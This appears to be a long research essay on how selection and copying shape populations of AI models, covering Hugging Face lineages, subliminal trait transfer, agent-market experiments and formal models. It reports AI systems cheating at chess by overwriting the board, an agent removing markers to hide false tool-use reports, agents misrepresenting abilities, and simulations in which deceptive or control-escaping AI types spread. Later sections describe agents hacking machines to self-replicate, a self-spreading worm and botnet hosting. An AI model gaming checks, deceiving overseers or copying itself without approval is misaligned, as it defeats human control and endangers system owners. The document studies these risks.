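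Lo and Zhao model a case in which design and selection favor different behavior. In each generation, individuals choose between two actions. Only one succeeds, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members choose it.

Suppose the agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that score best with an evaluator that wrongly favours an even split. Trying more variants brings them to the even split sooner, and their scores rise as they approach it. At that split, the population grows about 18% less per generation than it could, so after ten generations it is typically about a seventh of the size it could have been.

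Selection can eventually correct this, because lineages closer to the 80% split outgrow the rest, though Lo and Zhao warn that it may take a long time. Selection moves the population towards whatever behaviour reproduces fastest, whether or not anyone wanted it.

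## Copied and fine-tuned models as an evolving population

The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts the largest collection of AI models that outsiders can inspect. The collection grew from 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research. Many people who upload a modified model there record which model they started from. Researchers can use these records to check how well real models meet Lewontin's three conditions.

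### Family trees of open models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes data on 1.86 million models. Each model's page has metadata listing details such as its licence, languages and task. The metadata can also name the model's parent, and the researchers used these links to build family trees.

Besides fine-tuned models, the trees contain quantised copies, which store the parent's weights less precisely to save memory; adapters, which are small add-ons that change the parent's behaviour; and merges, which combine several models. IBM's granite-3.1 has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 are quantised copies and 5 are fine-tuned models, and only 2 of the fine-tuned models have children. Some models on the site are nearly 40 generations from their earliest ancestor.

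Laufer and colleagues then compared related models, using only fine-tuned ones so that each had a single parent. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA and scored two models as similar if their metadata shared terms, giving rare terms more weight. Related models were more alike than random pairs, so models pass on traits in this limited sense.

However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random. Each child shares eight traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share six or seven. If every child instead changes the same two traits in the same way, siblings share all ten. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and mostly go in one direction. Some of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the labels,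 since about 30% of derivatives have documentation that mentions automatic generation.

Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. Most changes went from restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0. This is surprising because some restrictive licences require derivatives to keep their terms. The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84% of the changes go down the ranking, compared with about half if the changes were random. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents, drifted towards English, and had documentation about half as long.

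All of these traits come from labels and text that people attach to models. Laufer and colleagues did not run the models or examine their weights, so they did not measure a tendency to expand. How closely a model's labels match its parent's may not show how similarly the two behave. The family trees are also incomplete, because they include only the links that people recorded.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market and developers' habits causes the drifts. In the Price equation, though, a systematic difference between parents and children belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. Showing that selection favours permissive licences would require evidence that models with them leave more descendants. The drift towards permissive licences doesn't show this, and many of the models with restrictive licences are at the top of large family trees.

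### How often a change to a design helps

Selection also needs some of the variation to be useful. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) estimated how often changes to a network's design help or harm it, using 161 papers with experiments that removed or altered one component and measured performance again. Of 568 removals, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1–6% of mutations were beneficial.

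By these numbers, 32% of removals did no harm. That is within the 10% to 40% range in which Iliopoulos and colleagues expect new abilities to evolve best, and far above their estimate for ordinary machine code. Spiro goes further and argues that AI and living things follow the same statistical laws of evolution, because the distribution of harmful and helpful changes has a similar shape in both.

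The evidence for such laws is weak. For most organisms, Spiro had only summary statistics and generated artificial data from them, so the AI results were compared partly with reconstructed data. The 13% figure is also doubtful. None of the 140 experiments Spiro collected by hand, all of them removals, improved the network, so all the beneficial removals come from papers that a language model read and summarised. Researchers may also be more likely to publish experiments on successful designs. Spiro acknowledges that randomly removing parts from any system built from separate parts, such as ordinary software, might produce a similar pattern.

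These experiments also measure changes in a network's score rather than fitness. A component that improves the score spreads only if developers adopt it in later models.

### What makes a model popular as a parent

Some models leave far more descendants than others. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and 82,506 of Google's models, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Developers had added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day that year. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's figures cover only its own site, and Alibaba also distributes models through ModelScope, as The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes. About 86% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2%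 of all downloads.

Which model family has the highest fitness depends on what counts as a descendant. An undated dataset on Hugging Face, with slightly lower totals, separates descendants by kind.

| Organisation | Models with derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | All derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 271 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 134,553 |
| Google | 350 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 74,703 |
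| Black Forest Labs | 17 | 37,779 | 812 | 38,823 |
| Meta (without its Facebook account) | 72 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 38,818 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 7,439 |

Qwen has the most derivatives overall, but Google has more fine-tuned models. Meta's models average 539 derivatives each, more than Qwen's 497. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, averages nearly 2,300 per model, almost all of them adapters.

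A model can be heavily used but have few derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that two DeepSeek models accounted for up to 75.6% of the text it tracked in June 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. DeepSeek has few derivatives, probably because its main models are too large for most developers to fine-tune. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, and The Next Web attributes the reach of Alibaba's Qwen models to this volume and to permissive licences.

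Popularity can also fade quickly. Models based on those of the French company Mistral made up 57% of derivatives at their peak in December 2023, before Qwen overtook them. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, to leave out abandoned experiments, and finds that Qwen's share kept growing throughout 2025. One reason may be that developers who have already fine-tuned a Qwen model know how to do it again, so a family can gain descendants partly because it already has many.

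None of these advantages involves a model gathering resources for itself. But a popular parent model can also pass on traits that had nothing to do with why developers chose it. If Qwen's base models had a slight tendency to rent too many servers, more than 150,000 derivatives could start out with it. How many kept it would depend on whether it survived further training.

### What survives fine-tuning

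A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, and many adapters leave them completely unchanged. A common method for making adapters is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces a table of weights W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where only the two narrow tables B and A change during training. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α sets how strongly the adapter affects the result. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers for it, or 0.4% as many.

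Behaviour is less stable than this suggests, because a small change to the weights can alter it. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples reversed most of the model's choices. Further fine-tuning seems able to weaken safety training too, since fine-tuning on harmless data partly undid the effects of post-training in Tice and colleagues' models.

Models can also acquire harmful tendencies from data that looks harmless. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used teacher models that misbehaved on medical or financial tasks because of earlier training, and passed the misbehaviour on through answers to mathematics problems. The effect was strongest when a model from the teacher's own family wrote the answers, but it was still substantial when a different model did.

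### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found that distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, can pass on traits that don't appear in those outputs. They named this subliminal learning. In their experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers also came to prefer owls. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), this worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but failed when, for example, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

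A toy network shows how this can happen. It has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. It outputs the number a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is b. Training a teacher copy to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also raises its output from 0 to 1. A student copy starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number. Both weights affect that number equally, so gradient training raises each to 0.5, which increases the student's preference for owls. If the preference depended instead on a weight that didn't affect the number, the same training would leave it unchanged.

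Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits pass on in the same way. They had a Qwen model play chess against a strong program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then trained three students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so fine-tuning on numbers did not by itself make the model cheat more.

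In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. They had partly acquired the habit, and a developer who never tested prompts with women's names would miss it.

In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. Students also picked up the French habit from the written numbers alone, but more weakly, even with 50 times as much data. The researchers did not test whether students can pick up a tendency to gather resources this way.

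Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because the student needs the same internal links as the teacher between a preference and its effect on the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a weaker effect can occur without a shared base. They trained many small students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

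| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. These experiments mostly used very small models and simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between larger models with different bases. A teacher good at counting letters improved a student from its own base model, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. A shared base therefore seems to help a great deal in some set-ups but is not always necessary.

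The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the student was given the same opening instruction as in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model.

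Subliminal learning matters more in a population where many models are closely related. If a developer trains one Qwen derivative on another's outputs, the two may share a base model, and transfer through written text is strongest between models that do. If a tendency to acquire servers or money behaves like the tendencies in these experiments, removing every mention of servers or money from the data would not reliably stop it from transferring.

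### How faithful the copying has to be

Imperfect heredity can outweigh selection. Suppose 10 of 100 models carry a trait that makes developers more likely to build on them. These 10 leave an average of 1.5 descendants each, while the other 90 leave an average of one, so the next generation has 15 + 90 = 105 models. If 80% of the carriers' descendants keep the trait, 12 of the 105 have it, and its share rises from 10% to 11.4%. If only 60% keep it, 9 have it, and its share falls to 8.6%.

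In the Price equation, selection adds 4.3 percentage points to the trait's share in both cases. Imperfect transmission subtracts 2.9 points when 80% keep the trait and 5.7 points when 60% do. The share would stay at 10% if exactly 70% kept it.

Even with 80% retention, the trait would not take over. As carriers become more common, average fitness rises and their advantage over the average shrinks. When 40 of 100 models carry the trait, those 40 leave 60 of the next generation's 120 models. Of those 60, 80% keep the trait, which makes 48 carriers out of 120, so the share stays at 40%.

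Distillation could change the result by spreading the trait to models whose parents lacked it. In the case with 60% retention, suppose 2% of the other 90 descendants pick up the trait from training data. That adds 1.8 carriers on average, so the share rises slightly to 10.3% instead of falling. Measuring heredity only between a fork and its recorded parent would miss this kind of spread.

### When model lineages count as Darwinian

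*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* states formally when a population of models meets Lewontin's conditions. New models must inherit substantial structure from older ones, such as weights, design or training data. Lineages must differ in which situations they can tell apart, and these differences must come from changes that later models inherit. People must also be more likely to copy or build on models that perform better overall in use.

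If all these assumptions hold, the population has heredity, variation and differential reproduction. The assumptions are nearly the same as the conclusion, so the proof is mainly useful as a list of things to check. Hugging Face records support the claims that models inherit structure and that some are copied more than others, but they don't establish that better performance causes the copying.

A second result predicts where selection leads, but under stricter assumptions. A lineage's fitness must depend only on its own performance, not on which other models are common. Developers must also choose parents in proportion to fitness, and the tasks must stay roughly the same. Under these assumptions, selection pushes the population towards models that can tell apart the situations their tasks require them to. In an experiment with populations of very small language models, selection had a weak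 but persistent effect in this direction.

The open-model population probably violates these stricter assumptions. If developers choose Qwen because many others use it, its fitness depends on how common it is. The tasks also change as people move from chatbots to agents. The paper says its assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market, and presents the result as a source of hypotheses.

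The formal result also does not specifically address expansion. It defines fitness as success at tasks, so a tendency to gather resources would spread only if it improved performance or accompanied a trait that did. Researchers could test this by giving a sample of open parent models and their derivatives the same tasks, with more servers available than the tasks need, and recording how many each model takes. They could then use the family trees to check whether derivatives resemble their parents in how many servers they take, and whether the models that take more also have more descendants.

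## Selection among competing AI agents in experiments and mathematical models

The family trees on Hugging Face show which models people built on, but not why. In an experiment, researchers can decide what makes a variant get copied more and then see which traits spread. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in a small market where AI agents earned money by doing arithmetic.

### A market for arithmetic

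Each run began with 20 agents, all running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token an agent wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude write an altered version of that survivor's prompt for a new agent. They ran each market ten times, along with a control that had no payments.

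| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because of its prices. An agent that writes out its working in 450 tokens and is usually right would lose 350 units a round and go bankrupt in the third round. An agent that writes 150 tokens and is usually wrong would lose 50 units a round and last until the 21st.

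Accuracy and token use were what biologists call correlated traits, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as high in the control (0.78), so it comes from how the model does arithmetic, not from the market. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with fitness in the second market, although no rule there was based on accuracy.

In the control, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. Any consistent trend would therefore have to come from how Claude rewrites prompts. The rise from 38% to 67% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate. If so, rewriting could account for up to half of the improvement in the market with fines. It probably accounts for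 less, because that market replaced an average of only 0.74 agents a round, so Claude rewrote fewer prompts. The token market is better evidence of selection, since accuracy there ended 57 percentage points below the control.

Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each agent back to one of the 20 founders. By the last round of the control, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants, so chance alone had eliminated about two-thirds of the lineages. In the token market, an average of 1.3 founders did, and the largest lineage made up 93% of the population, compared with 32% in the control. Chance could likewise explain part of a model family's dominance on Hugging Face.

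The researchers never told the agents about the fines, the charges or bankruptcy, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. The Claude model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. No agent could have worked out that short answers would help it survive, yet by the end some prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". This is good evidence that selection alone can change how language model agents behave, although it comes from one model and one kind of task.

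The experiment did not test any expansionary trait. The agents could only answer questions, and the researchers measured only accuracy and token use. But the token market shows that competition can make agents use less of a resource when they have to pay for it. To test for an expansionary drive, researchers could let agents rent extra computing time and vary its price. They could then give the surviving prompts a task where extra time is useless and see whether the agents still rent it.

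### Selection, training and reasoning

Agents that know the rules can also change by reasoning about them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received double that amount. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units went on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

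Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over generations and ended with the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little sign of developing better ways to cooperate, and GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Runs with the same model also differed, depending partly on the strategies the first agents wrote.

Generosity is hard to explain by selection alone, because an agent that gives 5 units away falls behind one that keeps them. It can survive if agents refuse to give to those with a record of meanness. In a standard version of the game, a gift costs the giver c and brings the receiver b. Giving only to agents with a good record then withstands free riders if

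qb > c,

where q is the chance that the giver knows the receiver's record. When gifts double in value, b is 2c, so q has to be above one half. The agents did see information about each other's past behaviour, and Claude's strategies used it in increasingly intricate ways to punish free riders.

The agents read in their prompt that they should finish with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive. They could therefore reason about what would help them, much as the agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment arrived at truces through reasoning. The study also had no neutral control, so part of the change may come from how each model tends to revise strategies. Selection and reasoning probably both contributed, but the design can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether the agents had a drive to expand, because gathering units was their assigned task.

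Pilgrim and colleagues describe two other experiments in which agents changed without population-level selection. In 2025, El and Zou fine-tuned models to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting, and the models also became more harmful. Training caused this change by altering the models' weights. In 2026, Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts, reflect and rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This change came from each agent's reasoning and was stored in text.

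A trait can start in one of these ways and spread in another. If a company copied the instructions of Ying's most successful bidder to a hundred new agents, selection would spread a deception that one agent had worked out by reasoning, and the new agents would not have to rediscover it.

### AI systems that design their successors

The arithmetic market ran for only 25 rounds and the giving game for only ten generations. To ask where selection might lead in the long run, researchers use mathematical models. Harris considers programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. The population changes according to

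yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t).

Here yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, and fₙ is its fitness, meaning the computing power that people allocate to its successors. Qₘₙ is the probability that program n designs program m. People control f but not Q. The programs form a branching tree in which no design comes back by chance, whereas a DNA mutation can reverse an earlier one.

Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program may design a worse successor, which designs a worse one in turn. A program's long-run success depends on how fast all its descendants multiply, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations, the first has 3 descendants and the second has 8.

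Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Once a good design appears, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate. If they double every generation while the rest of the population grows by a factor of 1.8, their share rises from 1% to about two-thirds in 50 generations.

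This is reassuring only if people allocate computing power to the right things. Harris also considers a case in which fitness has two parts,

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who judge the program. Suppose capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 3. Only a program with the maximum of both reaches 13, so the population approaches maximum deception as well as maximum capability. A much smaller reward for deception would lead to the same outcome, though it might take longer.

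The result depends on the two parts being independent. If deceiving people took effort that made a program less capable, the fittest program might deceive only a little or not at all. The proof would work equally well with resource-gathering in place of deception. If programs that rent more servers appear more useful and so receive more computing power for their successors, selection will favour renting servers, as long as doing so doesn't make the programs less fit in other ways.

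Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, although he accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the task. Cicala and colleagues' Z80 programs did something similar by evolving to behave differently during an automatic test. A high average fitness is also not very reassuring if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

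### When test scores decide which models get copied

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats each AI model as a set of beliefs that its descendants inherit. Each belief has one number for how it affects the model's score on a safety test and another for its real value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A model's chance of becoming a parent depends only on its score F:

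pᵢ = e^(βFᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βFⱼ).

The number β sets the strength of selection. If β is 5, a model that scores 0.6 is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.4. If β is 15, it is 20 times as likely.

In the simplest version, the two numbers follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The initial share of deceptive beliefs is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. When Eicher simulated selection with ρ at 0, the deceptive share rose to 35% on average. Selection removes beliefs that lower the score, including good ones, so the harmful beliefs that raise it make up more of what remains. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs were left.

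Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but hardly changed their final makeup. Across the selection strengths (β) that Eicher tried, the deceptive share of the final population stayed between 19% and 21%. If the test is poor, then, discarding low-scoring models more strictly will not solve the problem.

In a more complicated version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% were deceptive at the end. Part of this increase may not be real, because some beliefs from the neutral group also score well and have negative value.

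Eicher tried several remedies in this version. Making the test track real value better over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but scores fell. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the models' real value. Combining both remedies with mutation, in which descendants randomly swap some beliefs for others, worked best. It reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the three measures in pairs, so two of them might be enough.

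These results depend on the assumption that a model's real value never affects how often people copy it. That may be roughly true when the harms appear late or fall on strangers. It is less plausible when customers are harmed themselves, as airline passengers are.

### How quickly outcomes correct a bad test

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao make reproduction depend on what happens in the world, even if a faulty evaluator guides how agents improve themselves. In their two-action model, a lineage grows fastest when its inherited probability f of choosing the first action equals the chance p that this action succeeds. Otherwise it loses

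R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in expected logarithmic growth per generation. For small values, this is close to the percentage by which it grows more slowly.

Lo and Zhao simulated a change in p from 40% to 60% when only one individual in 10,000 already behaved in the way that was best after the change. Selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss. This fell to 22 generations when individuals also passed on what they had learned, to about 6 when they also generated one new variant of their behaviour per generation, and to about 4 when they generated ten.

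A small error by the evaluator does less harm per generation than a large one, but it lasts far longer. Suppose the evaluator wrongly steers most of the population towards 55%. R is then about 0.005, so a lineage that stays at 60% grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. If that lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator instead kept the others at 40%, the same lineage would need only about 114 generations.

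This correction is possible only if some lineage already behaves correctly, because the theory leaves out mutation. It also depends on people copying agents that work rather than agents that merely score well. Lo and Zhao mention a self-modifying agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect when it falsely reported using a tool. If agents are copied based on score alone, nothing in the process will correct this behavior.

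### When helping people brings more copies

People can also try to make helpful behaviour advantageous for AI systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI instances that can either use a fraction c of their resources to serve people or use everything to copy themselves. In this model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, and a lineage is a group of instances that inherit the same chance of helping.

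A healthier or richer human population may support more AI, but selfish lineages benefit from this as much as helpful ones do. Helpfulness spreads only if it brings a lineage something its rivals don't get. Lo and Zhao find such an advantage in shared failures. Instances of a lineage run on the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If people mainly restore the helpful ones, helping works like insurance. The share of instances that selection favours being helpful is

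f* = p/c − ((1 − p)/(2s − 1)) · (1 − s + h_A/h_H),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. In this formula, p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation. People restore a helpful instance with probability s, which is above one half, and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

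Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, and lineages can't restore themselves. If people can always tell helpful instances from selfish ones, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of instances help. That share falls to about 15% when people are 95% accurate, 8% at 90%, and zero at 85%. If a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours a lineage in which no instances help, however accurate people are.

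The mixture of helpful and selfish instances depends on each instance choosing independently. If copies of one model all act alike, as they often do, their lineage can't spread its risk, so in theory, selection favours lineages that are entirely helpful or entirely selfish. With the numbers above, the entirely helpful lineage wins only if people's accuracy exceeds about 99.4%.

A more direct method is to reward helpful instances in normal times as well. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal output, selection favours helping all the time when

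(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy playing a role similar to relatedness. If helping costs 10% and people are 90% accurate, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

Several changes could undermine these incentives. AI lineages might invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small part of each. People might also leave the checking to others, since everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they did the checking. If AI can grow without human help, the outcome can depend on chance. In only 52% of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point did AI become helpful enough, soon enough, for lasting human growth. In this theory, AI that depends entirely on people for repairs can't drive their numbers to zero, because its own population would collapse as theirs shrank.

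### Why harsher penalties can backfire

As long as people control which systems run, they can also penalise selfish ones by letting them make fewer copies. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI: one that is openly selfish, one that really helps, one that only pretends to help, and one that escapes human control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, and people misjudge 10% of the instances they check. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with an unpenalised selfish type.

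| Penalty | Openly selfish | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selfish instances win when the penalty is below about 12%. Pretenders win when it is above about 56%, because people mistakenly penalise some helpful instances while the pretenders avoid the penalty. Helpful instances win only between those levels. If people misjudged only 5% of instances, the helpful type would win even at the maximum penalty, with a growth factor of 0.855 against 0.85 for pretenders. In this example, more accurate checks are therefore safer than harsher penalties.

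Helpfulness that penalties established may not last once people lose control of how AI systems are copied. If helping reduces a lineage's copying by 5% per generation and brings no advantage, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. They stress that such reductions and the error rates in their theory are hard to estimate, and that its thresholds are not forecasts.

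None of the four theories includes an agent that can rent more servers than its task needs, but their reasoning applies to one. A ban on excess servers would work only while someone enforced it accurately. Charging agents for every server would also discourage waste, and nobody would have to judge the agents' motives. The token charge in the arithmetic market similarly shortened answers, but it also made them worse, so people would still have to check the agents' work.

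## AI systems that copy themselves or are copied as text

Penalties and server charges can only restrain AI systems that people can find and switch off. An ecosystem scenario requires AI systems to reproduce without anyone's approval. An agent could do this by copying its model's weights to another machine, or by copying only the short text files that give it its character. A chatbot could also lead its users to paste its instructions into new chats. Whether any of these methods could sustain a population depends on how often copying succeeds, what resources it takes and how easily people can stop it.

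### Copying the weights

Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 and 2025 that language model agents could copy their own weights and start the copy. In one test, a model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agent already had direct access to the place where the copy would run, so it did not have to break in.

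Black, Stickland and colleagues tested the steps separately in RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on other computers and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would solve a task about half the time. The success rate for the whole sequence can also be much lower than the rate for each step. If a model completes each of four steps half the time, it completes all four in about 6% of attempts. Black and colleagues concluded that models at the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

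In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a second computer and install a working model there, along with the agent software. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
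| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Opus 4.6 was the most successful at spreading a model, but it could not copy itself because agents that use Claude through Anthropic's service cannot access its weights. It copied Qwen instead, so Qwen, which had a lower success rate, would have to do any further copying.

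The copies could also copy themselves. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked new targets, they succeeded in 9% of attempts in the second round and 6% in the third, again excluding refusals. In another test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and then to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

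If 33% of attempts succeed, the population grows only if each copy tries at least four suitable machines before someone removes it. At 6%, each copy has to try at least 17. The experiment supplied the next machine at every step, and each machine had a single easy weakness and no defences. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough to run the model.

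Machines too weak to run a model can use one hosted on stronger machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that installs an open-weight model on the powerful machines it takes over. Copies on weaker devices send their questions to those machines. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 computers and devices with known weaknesses, the worm spread to 20.4 of them on average and reached up to seven generations. Unlike conventional worms, which carry a fixed list of attacks, it worked out a separate plan for each target. But people had designed it to spread, and every copy relied on the same model.

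### Very cheap hardware

Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), asked whether AI models could copy themselves using only household devices. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes a model with 9 billion weights that got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test, they split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box had enough memory for the whole model.

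The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. The report also cites the researchers' estimate that a botnet of two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, but that together the copies would do only as much work as about 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. A real botnet called Kimwolf has reached that size.

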